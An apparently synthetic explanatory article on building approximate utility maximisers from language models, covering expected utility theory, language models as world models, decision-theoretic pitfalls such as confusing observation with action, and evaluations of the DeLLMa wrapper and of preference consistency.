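# Turning Language Models into Approximate Utility Maximisers

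## Utility functions, language models and the reason for combining them

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, given the text so far. A utility function assigns each outcome a number, which is higher for outcomes that an agent prefers. In decision theory, the study of choice under uncertainty, the recommended action is the one with the highest expected utility, which is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Language models can supply probabilities for almost anything people write about, but they have no stated goal. Several proposals therefore combine a language model, which predicts what will follow from each action, with a utility function, which scores the predicted outcomes, and a procedure that picks the action with the best score. One can describe the resulting agent's behaviour, at least roughly, as maximising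 expected utility.

### From predicted text to an agent

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Barolo (2026), in *From Tokens To Agents*, puts a typical vocabulary at 50,000 to 200,000 tokens. After the words "The study found that", a model might give 8% to "participants", 6% to "women", 5% to "men" and ever smaller shares to thousands of others. A separate step draws one token from this distribution, adds it to the text and runs the model again, until the model produces a token that marks the end. The probability of a whole reply is the product of these steps:

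p(reply | prompt) = p(token 1 | prompt) × p(token 2 | prompt, token 1) × …

Greedy decoding maximises the probability of each next token by always taking the most probable one. When tokens are drawn at random instead, a temperature below 1 shifts the draw towards likely tokens, and a temperature above 1 spreads it more evenly. Neither setting takes the quality of the reply into account.

In pre-training, developers run the model over trillions of tokens of text and adjust its parameters so that it gives the actual next token a higher probability. A model with only this training is called a base model. It is trained to produce likely text, which Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025) stress in *Position* is very different from correct text. For example, a textbook may print a question, then a wrong answer, then an explanation of the mistake. A base model that has learned this pattern may answer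 a question wrongly and still be doing what it was trained to do. Chan et al. argue that better training data would not fix this, because good textbooks also contain deliberate mistakes.

Developers turn a base model into an assistant such as ChatGPT by training it further. In supervised fine-tuning, they continue the next-token training on instructions paired with good responses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rank several responses to the same prompt, a second network learns to predict the rankings as a numerical score, and the developers adjust the language model to make high-scoring responses more probable. Barolo compares two versions of a small model, Ministral 3B. Given an instruction, the base version continues it as if it were the start of a document, while the fine-tuned version responds to it. The training steps vary between models. Among the open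 models in *Represented but misread* (2026), OLMo 2 went through supervised fine-tuning, then a method that learns directly from preferred and rejected responses, then reinforcement learning on checkable answers, while one version of OLMo 3 went straight from base model to reinforcement learning.

This later training changes the probabilities, which matters when the model is meant to be a predictor. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) measured how far models' samples strayed from a target distribution, on a scale from 0 (a perfect match) to 1 (no overlap). The fine-tuned models strayed further than their base versions, by an average of 0.15 for Llama, 0.26 for Mistral and 0.34 for Qwen. Even so, every base model failed both of the targets with five options.

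An agent is a system that chooses actions over time in pursuit of a goal or score. A base model alone does not obviously qualify, since it outputs probabilities and something else has to choose. In most current agents, the language model chooses the actions. For example, when asked for today's weather in Vienna, the model writes a request for a weather service, an ordinary program carries out the request and pastes the result into the text, and the model continues from there, making as many further requests as the task needs. Alternatively, a wrapper, which is a program around the language model, can call the model for predictions or judgements and choose the action itself. The rule for choosing is then a piece of code that anyone can read.

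### Expected utility

That rule of choice needs a definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* defines the expected utility of an act as the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by how probable each outcome is if the agent performs the act:

EU(A) = Σ P(outcome, given A) × U(outcome)

Its example is a walker who must decide whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. Staying dry while carrying an umbrella has utility 5, getting wet has utility 0, and staying dry with free hands has utility 10.

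| | Rain (0.6) | No rain (0.4) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Leave it at home | 0 | 10 | 4 |

The walker should take the umbrella. If the three utilities were instead 4, 2 and 8, the order of the outcomes would be the same, but taking the umbrella would have expected utility 4 and leaving it would have 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so the walker should leave it. When an agent is uncertain, the best act can therefore depend on the distances between the utilities as well as their order. The choice of zero and unit doesn't matter, because adding a constant to every utility, or multiplying all of them by the same positive number, never changes which act has the highest expected utility.

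Most decision theorists today use "utility" to mean a measure of preference, and those preferences can be entirely selfless. Bentham and the other classical utilitarians used the word for pleasure or happiness. Utility also need not rise in proportion to money. Daniel Bernoulli pointed out in 1738 that a rich man may sensibly pay 9,000 ducats for an even chance of 20,000, but that a pauper would be foolish to do the same.

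### The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem

In 1944, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed how to derive numerical utilities from an agent's preferences. Their theorem concerns preferences between lotteries, which are prospects that yield various outcomes with known probabilities, and it requires those preferences to satisfy four axioms. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) uses the same four axioms to test language models.

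1. Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
2. Transitivity: an agent that likes L at least as much as M, and M at least as much as N, likes L at least as much as N.
3. Continuity: if M lies between L and N in the agent's preferences, some gamble between L and N is exactly as good as M.
4. Independence: if the agent prefers L to M, it also prefers a gamble between L and some third lottery to a gamble between M and that same third lottery, so long as the odds are the same in both and leave L and M some chance.

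According to the theorem, preferences satisfy all four axioms exactly when there is a utility function such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The function is unique except for the choice of zero point and unit.

The proof also gives a way to measure utility on a scale where the worst outcome has utility 0 and the best has utility 1. To find the utility of an outcome X in between, we offer the agent a choice between X for certain and a gamble that yields the best outcome with probability p and the worst otherwise. The agent takes the gamble when p is near 1 and keeps X when p is near 0. Continuity guarantees that it is indifferent at some p in between. If that p is 0.6, then X has utility 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6.

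The independence axiom then lets us replace any outcome in a lottery with its equivalent gamble. Suppose the same procedure gives another outcome, Y, a utility of 0.2. A coin toss between X and Y is then worth as much to the agent as a 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 40% chance of the best outcome. An agent that obeys the axioms will therefore prefer an outcome with utility 0.45 to the coin toss, and the coin toss to an outcome with utility 0.35. Any lottery, however complicated, reduces to a gamble between the best and worst outcomes, and the agent prefers the lottery with the larger chance of the best.

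The theorem does not specify what the agent prefers or imply that the agent represents any numbers internally. Whether a rational agent must obey the axioms is a separate dispute.

### An assistant with three possible replies

We can compare agents using an example in which an assistant chooses one of three replies, A, B or C, to send a user. The base model gives each reply a probability, and a predictor estimates the score out of 10 that the user will give it. The predicted score is the utility.

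| Reply | Probability under the base model | Predicted score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 5 |
| B | 0.25 | 6 |
| C | 0.05 | 9 |

An assistant that draws its replies from the base model has an average predicted score of 0.70 × 5 + 0.25 × 6 + 0.05 × 9 = 5.45. One that always sends the most probable reply sends A and gets 5, slightly below that average. A maximiser always sends C and gets 9, if the prediction is right. It does not use the base model's probabilities, so it would still send C every time if the base model gave C one chance in a million and the predicted score stayed the same.

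### Three meanings of "utility maximiser"

People use the phrase "utility maximiser" for quite different systems, and a good deal of confusion follows from it.

In the most literal sense, a utility maximiser is a program that calculates the expected utility of each available action and takes the action with the highest. We can call this a calculating maximiser. *Language Models can be Utility-Maximising Agents*, a forum post, describes one built from a trained predictor and a loop. The program goes through every possible action, has the model predict the total future reward after each, and performs the action with the largest prediction. In the example, a calculating maximiser looks up the values 5, 6 and 9 and sends C.

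Others mean a model that developers have trained on a reward, a number given to each output that training is meant to raise. RLHF is the familiar example. A reward-trained model may come to send C nearly always, but it doesn't have to compare any scores to do so. The reward is used to change the model during training, and it doesn't guarantee what the model will do in situations unlike those in training.

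Economists often require only that a system's choices fit a utility function, whatever goes on inside it. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) treats language models this way. The models had to accept or decline contracts that paid off only if they succeeded at a task. From their decisions and their own estimates of success, the study computed the utility function over profit that each model approximately followed, then used the function's curvature to measure how strongly the model avoided risk. All the functions rose with profit, as one would expect of a rational decision-maker. Nobody had specified these functions beforehand, and the study did not need to find them inside the models.

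A fit of this kind can fail. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) treats a model's token probabilities as choices that reveal preferences, and states that nothing in the architecture makes those preferences stable, so stability has to be tested. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) suggests that exact maximisation may be too strict a model of such agents, and discusses looser models, such as one that adds a random amount to each action's utility before the agent chooses. An approximate utility maximiser is therefore a system whose choices are predicted well by assuming that it picks the option with the highest expected utility under one fixed utility function, even if it occasionally picks another.

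An observer who sees an assistant send C again and again cannot tell from the replies alone whether it is a calculating maximiser or a reward-trained model. Nor can the observer tell that C's score is 9, because a score of 6.1 would lead to the same choice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, several philosophers raise a similar objection to reading too much into the theorem. They point out that an agent that can be represented with a utility function does not necessarily have one, since the same preferences also fit other representations in which the agent fails to maximise expected utility.

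### Why anyone would build one

The main reason to combine the two is to get an agent whose goal people can state. *Proposal*, a forum post that suggests a search over possible conversations in place of RLHF, argues that the goals of existing language-model agents are hard to make out. RLHF produces an agent that more or less tries to give people the answers they want, and a prompt can get a base model to imitate a helpful agent, but in neither case can one identify the agent's goal. The post contrasts these agents with AIXI, a theoretical agent that simply maximises its reward. The post's author hoped that a language-model agent with a goal as plain as AIXI's would be easier to study, perhaps without performing much worse. At the least, its faults might hint at faults to look for in RLHF models. A wrapper would also let researchers reuse earlier work on AI safety, much of which assumed an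 agent with an explicit goal.

The post proposes a design but reports no experiment, so these remain hopes. One commenter replied that such an agent would be very dangerous if it worked. Another doubted that this agent would be dangerous, since it acts only through text. The stated goal also has a weakness, because in the agent that goes through every action, the code for choosing is simple but the rewards it compares are a trained model's predictions. *Language Models can be Utility-Maximising Agents* acknowledges that giving the agent a utility function still leaves the problem of making sure that the model has inferred the right one.

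## Using a language model to predict the consequences of actions

A world model is the part of an agent that predicts what will follow from an action. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that the term also covers video generators and learned simulators. For agents that work in text, *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang et al., 2026) defines a world model as a function that takes the current state and a candidate action and returns a description of the next state. The next state might be the web page that a click opens, the output of a command or a user's reply.

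A language model can do this job with little change. The wrapper writes down the situation so far, adds a candidate action as though the agent had already taken it, and lets the model continue the text. Each continuation is one guess at what would happen. The wrapper draws n of them, gives each a utility and takes the average:

EU(a) ≈ [U(outcome 1) + U(outcome 2) + … + U(outcome n)] / n

where the outcomes are samples from p(outcome | history, a). Suppose an assistant must send an angry customer either an apology or a refund. In ten continuations after the apology, five customers are satisfied (utility 8) and five leave (utility 0), so the apology scores 4. In ten continuations after the refund, nine are satisfied, at a utility of only 5 because the refund costs money, and one leaves. The refund scores 4.5, and the wrapper sends it.

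A sample average can miss rare outcomes. If the model assigns a disaster a probability of one in a thousand, a hundred sampled continuations will contain no disaster about 90% of the time, so the average will not reflect it. Samples from fine-tuned models also stray from the distribution they should follow, as described earlier. The wrapper can avoid sampling if the model predicts the utility directly.

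### Predicting the total reward

*Language Models can be Utility-Maximising Agents* takes this approach by training a transformer, the kind of neural network behind current language models, on records of actions, states and rewards. The rewards include the total that the agent can expect to collect later, so the model learns to predict these totals. The wrapper compares the predicted totals in the loop described earlier, and adds each action it performs to the record before choosing the next. According to the post, such agents will probably be less powerful than general language models because they need special training for each task.

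In *Cogito, Ergo Ludo*, Wang, Wu and Xu (2025) built a similar agent for three small puzzle games from Qwen3-4B, a small open language model. The agent starts without the rules. Before each move, the model predicts the next state and the reward for every available action, and the agent takes the action with the most favourable prediction. After an episode, the model rewrites its list of the game's rules, and the developers train it further on wins and losses. Its success rate peaked at 54% in Minesweeper, against 26% for an untrained version given the true rules, and reached 84% in Sokoban and 97% in Frozen Lake. These figures measure how often the agent won, not how accurate its predictions were. The predictions were sentences, so the agent compared descriptions of outcomes without calculating an average.

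### Asking for a high return

The post also describes a shortcut from a design called the Decision Transformer. The wrapper writes a high return (the total reward of an episode) into the record, and the model predicts the action that goes with it. This takes one prediction, rather than a separate prediction of the return for each action. According to the post, the shortcut reduces performance somewhat, but the agents can still find better strategies than those in their training data.

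Bayes' rule gives the probability that the model should assign to each action:

P(a | return = r) ∝ P(a) × P(return = r | a)

The formula favours actions that often accompany the requested return, whatever they bring on average. Suppose two actions appear equally often in the records. The first always gives a return of 6, while the second gives 10 one time in ten and 0 otherwise, averaging 1. A wrapper that compared average returns would choose the first action, but a model asked for a return of 10 will always choose the second, because every record with that return contains it. Those returns of 10 came from luck, but the formula gives the action as much weight as if they had come from skill.

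The factor P(a) also favours actions that were common in the records, even if they were common for no good reason. If the wrapper requests a return of 20, which nobody in the records ever got, the model has no examples to draw on. According to the post, these agents get confused when the requested return is out of reach.

### Observing an action and choosing it

Comparing average returns avoids confusing luck with skill, but the predictor has still learned from records in which somebody else chose the actions, usually for a reason. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) illustrates the problem with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows which box contains the prize and always opens it. A model trained on the expert's choices correctly learns that the box the expert opens contains the prize. When the model has to choose without knowing where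 the prize is, it picks a box at random. It then treats its own choice as if the expert had made it and predicts the prize with certainty, although the true chance is one half.

The same mistake can reverse a decision when payoffs are unequal. Let X be a hidden variable that is 1 with probability 0.2 and 0 otherwise. An expert sees X and always chooses the action A equal to X. The payoff is 10 if A and X are both 1, 6 if both are 0, and 0 if they differ.

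| Action | Average payoff in the expert's records | Average payoff for an agent that cannot see X |
|---|---|---|
| A = 1 | 10 | 0.2 × 10 = 2 |
| A = 0 | 6 | 0.8 × 6 = 4.8 |

In the records, the return is 10 after every A = 1 and 6 after every A = 0. A wrapper that relies on them plays A = 1, with a predicted return of 10, but gets 2 on average. It should play A = 0. The shortcut makes the same error, because the only records with a return of 10 are those in which the expert played A = 1. Ortega and colleagues give this as the reason planning by conditioning on a goal fails in general: the model wrongly treats a request for a high return as evidence that the hidden facts are favourable.

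The two columns come from two formulas:

E[U | a] = Σ P(x | a) × U(x, a)

E[U | do(a)] = Σ P(x) × U(x, a)

In the upper formula, the action counts as evidence about X. The notation do(a) means that the agent sets the action itself, without looking at X, so X keeps its original probability. The lower formula also depends on the payoff of a mismatch, which is missing from the expert's records because the expert never mismatched. Somebody has to supply that payoff or obtain it by experiment.

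Repeated choices don't necessarily correct the error. Ortega and colleagues simulated a row of five slot machines. The best pays out with probability 0.75 and the others with probability 0.25. The model has learned from an expert who knows which machine is best, and who plays it 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. If the model treats its own choices as the expert's, playing machine 3 multiplies the odds that machine 3 is the best, against any other machine, by 0.6/0.1 = 6. A failure to pay out divides those odds by only 3, so the model becomes more confident in machine 3 even when it fails. In two of three runs of twenty rounds, the model settled on a wrong machine. When the simulation treated the model's choices as interventions, the model ended up playing the best machine nearly every time in all three runs.

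A language model talking with a user is in a similar position. The user's words are observations, the model's words are actions, and the transcript records both in the same way. If the model writes that cheeseburgers are on the menu, it may continue as if that statement came from somebody who had read the menu. The post connects this with hallucination, the tendency of language models to state falsehoods confidently. One commenter finds the idea interesting but wants more evidence than the paper provides.

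Ortega and colleagues propose a remedy called counterfactual teaching. During training, the model predicts the expert's next action and then acts. The expert reveals what they would have done, and the training penalises the model for giving that action a low probability. The episode continues from the model's action, so the model learns what to expect after its own choices. This requires an expert who can respond in situations the model reaches. With recordings alone, the method fails as soon as the model departs from the recorded action, because the rest of the recording no longer applies. More recordings would not help, because one that begins with the model's action may come from a case with a different hidden fact. The paper left learning from recordings as an open problem, and most pre-training text consists of such recordings.

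The error shrinks when the observations reveal most of what the expert knew. A designer can therefore reduce it by including in the prompt whatever the original decision-makers could see.

### Evidential and causal decision theory

Expected utility weights each outcome by its probability if the agent performs the act, and philosophers disagree about what that "if" should mean. Evidential decision theory uses the probability of the outcome given the evidence that the agent performs the act, while causal decision theory counts only what the act would cause.

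Newcomb's problem is the standard case in which evidential and causal decision theory disagree. An agent can take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and an open box that holds $1,000. A forecaster who is right 99% of the time has already put $1 million in the closed box if they predicted that the agent would take only that box, and has left it empty otherwise. Agents who take only the closed box get $990,000 on average, while those who take both get $11,000, so evidential decision theory recommends taking only the closed box. Causal decision theory recommends taking both, because the choice can't change what is in the closed box and the open box adds $1,000 either way.

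*Language Models can be Utility-Maximising Agents* classifies its reward-predicting agent as an evidential decision theorist, which would take one box in Newcomb's problem and cooperate with copies of itself. The post claims that the same loop would yield a causal decision theorist if counterfactual teaching replaced ordinary training.

The long comment agrees that an agent which maximises the conditional prediction seems to be evidential, but disputes most of the rest. It attributes the problem with the hidden X to a change between training and use. The predictor learned from cases where A always equalled X, but the agent uses it where A and X are unrelated. The comment compares this to someone who notices that sick people go to the doctor and healthy people don't, and so stays at home to gain evidence of being healthy. It argues that the right predictor for an agent that cannot see X keeps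 P(x) fixed whatever the agent does, which gives 2 and 4.8. An evidential agent with this predictor plays A = 0, just as a causal agent does. Philosophers have a similar reply to older puzzles of this kind, called the tickle defence, which holds that an agent who already knows its own inclinations learns nothing more about their hidden cause from the act.

The comment is right about this case. The choice reverses because of who generated the training data, and both theories recommend A = 0 once the predictor fits the agent's own situation. They disagree only when the agent's choice remains evidence about something it doesn't cause, such as a forecaster's prediction or the choice of an identical copy. The comment also points out that Ortega and colleagues take the causal structure as given. Their method does not help a designer tell whether an action causes an outcome or shares a cause with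 it.

### Untested predictions and self-prediction

A predictor can also be wrong about actions that the agent never takes. The comment illustrates this with the five-and-ten problem, in which an agent can take either a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill, with no other consequences. Its predictor forecasts $5 for taking the five and nothing for taking the ten, so the agent takes the five and receives $5, as predicted. Since it never takes the ten, it never learns that the other prediction was wrong, and further training on its own record doesn't correct the error.

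The usual remedy is to have the agent sometimes choose at random during training, so that it tests every prediction against some evidence. According to the comment, in problems like Newcomb's this tends to produce behaviour closer to causal decision theory, because a random act doesn't depend on the agent's disposition. Random trials are also a poor way to learn about actions that could do serious harm.

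A related problem arises when an action's value depends on what the agent does afterwards. A predictor trained on human text will predict the later actions of a typical person, but the wrapper will choose those actions. Suppose action B leads to a second choice between an unusual move with utility 10 and an obvious move with utility 2, and people find the unusual move 5% of the time. Based on the predictor, B's expected utility is 0.05 × 10 + 0.95 × 2 = 2.4. If action C has a certain utility of 5, the wrapper chooses C. But B is actually worth 10, because after B the wrapper would compare the two moves and choose the unusual one.

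The developers could retrain the predictor on the wrapper's transcripts. However, these contain only the actions the wrapper takes, which brings back the five-and-ten problem, and they go out of date whenever anyone changes the wrapper. Alternatively, the wrapper can apply its decision rule at every simulated step, which amounts to a tree search. The search must stop at some depth because the wrapper consults the predictor, so predicting the wrapper exactly would require the predictor to predict its own answers without end.

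### How accurate the predictions are

An agent needs accurate predictions as well as suitable training data. The best results in the survey by Li and colleagues come from small, orderly environments. One study trained language models on tens of thousands of recorded episodes from each of five text environments. In two of them, the household game ALFWorld and a game about school science experiments, the models predicted the complete next state correctly about 99% of the time.

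Small errors add up over a long plan. If each step of a prediction has a 99% chance of being right, errors are independent and none is corrected, a 30-step prediction has a 74% chance of being entirely right, and a 100-step prediction has a 37% chance. At 95% per step, the chance for 30 steps is only 21%. These figures depend on the assumptions above. Real errors may grow faster, because after one wrong state every later prediction is based on the wrong situation, or they may matter less, because many mistakes don't change the utility.

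Web pages are harder to predict because a page may run to thousands of tokens, while a click changes only a few elements. Many systems therefore predict only the change. Li and colleagues report that short descriptions of the change worked about as well as full-page predictions for choosing the next few actions, but degraded fastest as plans grew longer.

A model trained to write predictions may still write inaccurate ones. In *Internalizing the Future*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to describe the likely course of its plan and state a probability of success before acting. When they taught it to do so only in the last stages of training, its forecasts were plausible but had little connection to what happened next. It did better when they first trained it on many records with summaries of the future added, and later rewarded it when the milestones it had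 forecast came about. They also penalised it by the squared gap between its stated probability and the result, so the penalty for a failure was 0.81 after a forecast of 90% and 0.36 after a forecast of 60%. The resulting agent outperformed agents trained by other methods on search and mathematics tasks.

An accurate predictor may be of little use to an agent that consults it badly. Kumar, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents*, cite an experiment in which access to a perfect simulator did not improve language-model agents' decisions. The agents often failed to call the simulator or misused its answers, and some did worse when they had to use it. The language model chose the actions in those agents, whereas a wrapper that scores every action in code always consults its predictor, so the finding somewhat favours wrappers.

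### Beliefs about the current state

Prediction also depends on knowing the present. If the agent is unsure which state s it is in, it should average over the possibilities:

P(outcome | history, a) = Σ P(s | history) × P(outcome | s, a)

The probabilities P(s | history) are the agent's belief about the current state. When a world model only simulates futures, this belief is left implicit in the predictions. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a driver who is about to change lanes but can't see the blind spot. A few simulated futures may all be safe by chance, whereas an explicit belief would show that it is uncertain what is in the blind spot and that the driver should look first.

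To test whether such beliefs help, Kumar and colleagues gave language-model agents a separate program to query about the current state. In ALFWorld, for example, the program starts by assigning equal probability to every place where the game might put an egg. When the agent searches a place and finds no egg, the program sets that place's probability to zero and rescales the rest. The experiment covered three language models, two agent designs and three text games. In every case, agents with access to the beliefs and a check on whether each proposed action was valid were more successful and faster than the plain agent.

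A version that only stored what the agent had already seen helped less. When some locations were more likely than others, agents given the probabilities solved tasks sooner than agents given only a list of possible places, although both ended with similar success.

The gains may not carry over to less tidy settings. The researchers wrote the belief programs by hand and built the games' rules into them. In one task, the agent had to heat an egg and put it in the dustbin, where the egg already was. The agent without beliefs ran out of moves searching cupboards and drawers. The belief program included the rule that the game never puts eggs in some of those places, information the other agent had no way to get. In two of the games, the strongest model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, already solved most tasks without beliefs, and adding them only made it slightly faster.

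### Whether capable agents must contain a world model

In most current agents, the language model chooses an action directly from the situation, without a separate world model. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel et al., 2025) proves that under certain conditions such an agent must have learned to predict its environment anyway.

The theorem assumes an environment with finitely many states, in which the agent can get from any state to any other, at least two actions are available, and the probabilities of what follows each action never change. It also assumes that the agent sees the full state and chooses without randomness. For any goal made up of a sequence of up to n sub-goals, or a choice between such sequences, the agent's probability of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best possible. The theorem does not require the agent to obey the von Neumann-Morgenstern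 axioms.

If P is the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, anyone who can observe the agent's choices for every goal can calculate an estimate of P with an error no larger than

√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

The proof works by giving the agent choices between two incompatible goals. For example, suppose a button lights a lamp with some unknown probability. We ask the agent to make the lamp light either at most 30 times in 100 presses or more than 30 times, see which goal it pursues, and repeat this with different thresholds. A competent agent switches goals when the threshold is near the true frequency, so its choices reveal the probability, much as choices between gambles revealed utilities in the von Neumann-Morgenstern procedure.

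For a transition with probability 0.5 and goals of 101 steps, the error is at most 0.07 if the agent is optimal and at most 0.10 if it succeeds half as often as an optimal agent. An agent that can carry out long plans, even unreliably, must therefore hold quite accurate information about its environment. The bound is much less informative about rare events, because the error can be large compared with a small probability. An agent may satisfy the theorem without having learned about a one-in-a-thousand disaster, even though such a disaster can greatly affect expected utility. Richens and colleagues also show that even an optimal agent need not contain a world model if its next action alone determines whether it achieves each of its goals.

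Conversations and web pages do not meet these conditions, since an agent rarely sees the full state and language models usually choose with some randomness. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to those cases and to less general agents. Neither theorem shows that any particular language model is competent enough for the theorem to apply to it. Both are about what an observer could work out from the agent's choices, so they don't imply that the network has a separate part that makes predictions, or that the agent uses such predictions to compare actions.

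The calculation also requires the observer to know which goal the agent is pursuing at each moment. Inverse reinforcement learning, a method for inferring an agent's goal from its behaviour, needs a world model to start from.

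## Calculating the best action from a list

When there are few enough possible actions to list, a wrapper can calculate each action's expected utility directly from the definition, using probabilities and utilities that the language model supplies.

### DeLLMa

*DeLLMa* (Liu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) introduces a wrapper of this kind for single decisions. The user writes a goal, a list of actions and some background, such as a report on the fruit market. The wrapper then works in four steps.

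1. The model names the unknown factors that could affect the goal, such as the weather or demand, and a few plausible values for each. A state consists of one value for every factor, so five factors with three values each give 3⁵ = 243 states.
2. The model rates each value on a six-point verbal scale from "very likely" to "very unlikely". The wrapper turns the ratings into numbers and rescales them so that each factor's probabilities add up to 1.
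3. The wrapper draws a sample of states and pairs every sampled state with every action. The model ranks these pairs in batches by how well they serve the user's goal, and the wrapper fits a utility function to the rankings.
4. Ordinary code averages the utilities for each action and returns the action with the highest average.

The wrapper treats the factors as independent, so the probability of a state is a product:

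P(state) = P(value of factor 1) × P(value of factor 2) × …

This keeps the calculation simple but ignores connections between factors. For example, a drought that cuts the harvest may also raise the price. The last step uses the sample average from the previous section. It evaluates every action on the same sampled states, so no action looks better merely because its samples were more favourable.

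To get utilities from rankings, DeLLMa uses the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 as a way to rank things from paired comparisons. It gives each item i a number uᵢ and assumes that

P(i ranks above j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(uᵢ − uⱼ))

Two items with equal numbers each win half the time. An item whose number is 1 higher wins 73% of the time, and one whose number is 3 higher wins 95%. A ranking of 32 pairs contains 496 comparisons, and the fitting program looks for the numbers that make those comparisons most probable. A variant of DeLLMa keeps only the 31 comparisons that involve the top-ranked pair. It did better on stocks, perhaps because the model's order for the rest was arbitrary.

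Suppose a farmer must choose between avocados and pears, and rain is the only unknown. The model rates normal rain "likely" and drought "unlikely". If the wrapper translates these as 0.6 and 0.2, rescaling them to sum to 1 gives 0.75 and 0.25. Suppose also that the model ranks avocados with normal rain first, then pears with normal rain, pears in a drought, and avocados in a drought, and that the fitted utilities are evenly spaced.

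| | Normal rain (0.75) | Drought (0.25) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avocados | 3 | 0 | 2.25 |
| Pears | 2 | 1 | 1.75 |

The wrapper recommends avocados. But perhaps a drought would bankrupt a farmer who had planted avocados, and that outcome deserves a utility of −3. Avocados would then have an expected utility of 1.5, and the farmer should plant pears, even though the ranking of outcomes is the same in both cases.

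The Bradley-Terry model can estimate the distances between utilities only when comparisons conflict. If avocados in a drought come last every time, a wider gap always fits the data better, so the size of the gap depends on the settings of the fitting program. The von Neumann-Morgenstern procedure derives these distances from choices between gambles. DeLLMa doesn't use such choices, so its utilities may not reflect how the user feels about risk.

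### Tests on fruit and stocks

Liu and colleagues tested DeLLMa on 120 farming problems and 120 stock problems. In the farming problems, the model received parts of a September 2021 report from the US Department of Agriculture and had to pick the fruit whose price times yield would be highest the following year. Each problem used one of the 120 possible sets of two or more fruits from a list of seven. In the stock problems, the model received 24 monthly prices for each stock and had to pick the one with the best return in December 2023.

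With GPT-4 as the language model and 64 sampled states per action, DeLLMa chose correctly in 73.3% of the farming problems and 64.2% of the stock problems. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, scored 33.3% and 35.0% when it answered the problems directly, at a similar cost. Its farming score was barely above the roughly 30% expected from picking fruits at random. According to Liu and colleagues, models that answer directly tend to repeat the report's overall tone and don't consider how things might turn out differently.

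These results are from 2024, and the models are now several generations old. The 240 test problems also had limited variety. The answers to all 120 farming problems come from one ranking of seven fruits in one year. The best fruit appears in 63 of these problems, so a method that picked that fruit whenever it appeared and got every other problem wrong would score 52.5%. The stock problems all concern the same month.

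A further test suggests that the probabilities contributed little to accuracy. On the farming problems, with 16 sampled states per action, Liu and colleagues replaced GPT-4's forecasts with uniform ones, which make every value of a factor equally likely. Accuracy fell from 60.0% to 58.3%, a difference of two problems out of 120. Gemini 1.5 also solved two fewer problems, while Claude 3 solved ten fewer.

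A wrong probability matters only if it changes which action comes out best. In the table above, avocados are the best choice whenever the chance of drought is below 50%, so forecasts of 10% and 40% lead to the same advice. DeLLMa's score is therefore not evidence that GPT-4's probabilities were good. Its advantage over direct answers probably came mostly from making the model compare fruits under specific circumstances. The test doesn't show how DeLLMa would do on problems where the probabilities decide the answer.

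If the forecasts mattered so little, the rankings matter a lot. Liu and colleagues compared the models' preferences between state-action pairs with those of humans. GPT-4 agreed with the human choice 70.4% of the time and Claude 3 agreed 65.3% of the time, while random choice would give 50%. Two humans agreed 77.5% of the time. However, the humans were the researchers themselves, who, like the models, were judging on behalf of an imagined farmer or investor.

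### Whether one utility function fits the answers

Other systems ask the model for numbers, such as the most a user would pay for a hotel room. Unlike rankings, these numbers could show how much more the user prefers one option to another, but only if they are consistent with each other. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) tested whether they are in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*. The model reads a short description of a user's tastes and answers on the user's behalf, so the test doesn't measure any preferences the model itself may have.

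The researchers asked two kinds of question. In item questions, they asked for the most the user would pay for an item. In pair questions, they described two offers with their prices and asked how much the price of the second would have to change for the user to be indifferent between them. A positive answer means that the second offer is better and could cost more.

The self-consistency hypothesis says that a single utility function U, measured in dollars, accounts for the average answers to all these questions. The average answer to an item question about x should be U(x). If the first offer is item x at price p and the second is item y at price q, the average answer to the pair question should be

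[U(y) − q] − [U(x) − p]

The hypothesis concerns averages, so random variation between calls doesn't count against it. U may assign any value to any item. The main assumption is that paying a dollar always reduces the user's utility by the same amount, which may not be true for someone on a tight budget.

One test compares the model's answers to item questions with its answers to pair questions. Suppose room X costs $150 and room Y costs $200, and the model's average answers to the item questions are that the user would pay up to $180 for X and $260 for Y. X then leaves the user $30 better off and Y leaves them $60 better off, so Y could cost $30 more and still be as good a choice as X. If the average answer to the pair question is $10, the two methods differ by $20, or 11% of the rooms' average price.

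The path test uses only questions about pairs of offers. If moving from X to a third offer is worth $25 to the user, and moving from there to Y is worth −$5, then moving from X to Y should be worth $20. The researchers compared sums like this with the answer given when asked directly about X and Y.

They wrote 300 questions about flights, apartments and hotels and asked six models each one 15 times. In the table below, the misfit is the typical (root-mean-square) gap between a model's average answers and the utility function that fits them best, as a percentage of the typical price. The last two columns cover the 48 comparisons between item and pair questions. They give the share in which the two methods disagreed by more than chance would explain, and the share in which the methods clearly favoured opposite offers.

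| Model | Misfit, flights | Misfit, apartments | Misfit, hotels | Methods disagree | Opposite offers favoured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.6% | 1.6% | 19.9% | 85.4% | 12.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2.1% | 2.0% | 18.9% | 77.1% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.0% | 2.2% | 19.2% | 83.3% | 2.1% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 3.0% | 3.2% | 23.2% | 64.6% | 4.2% |
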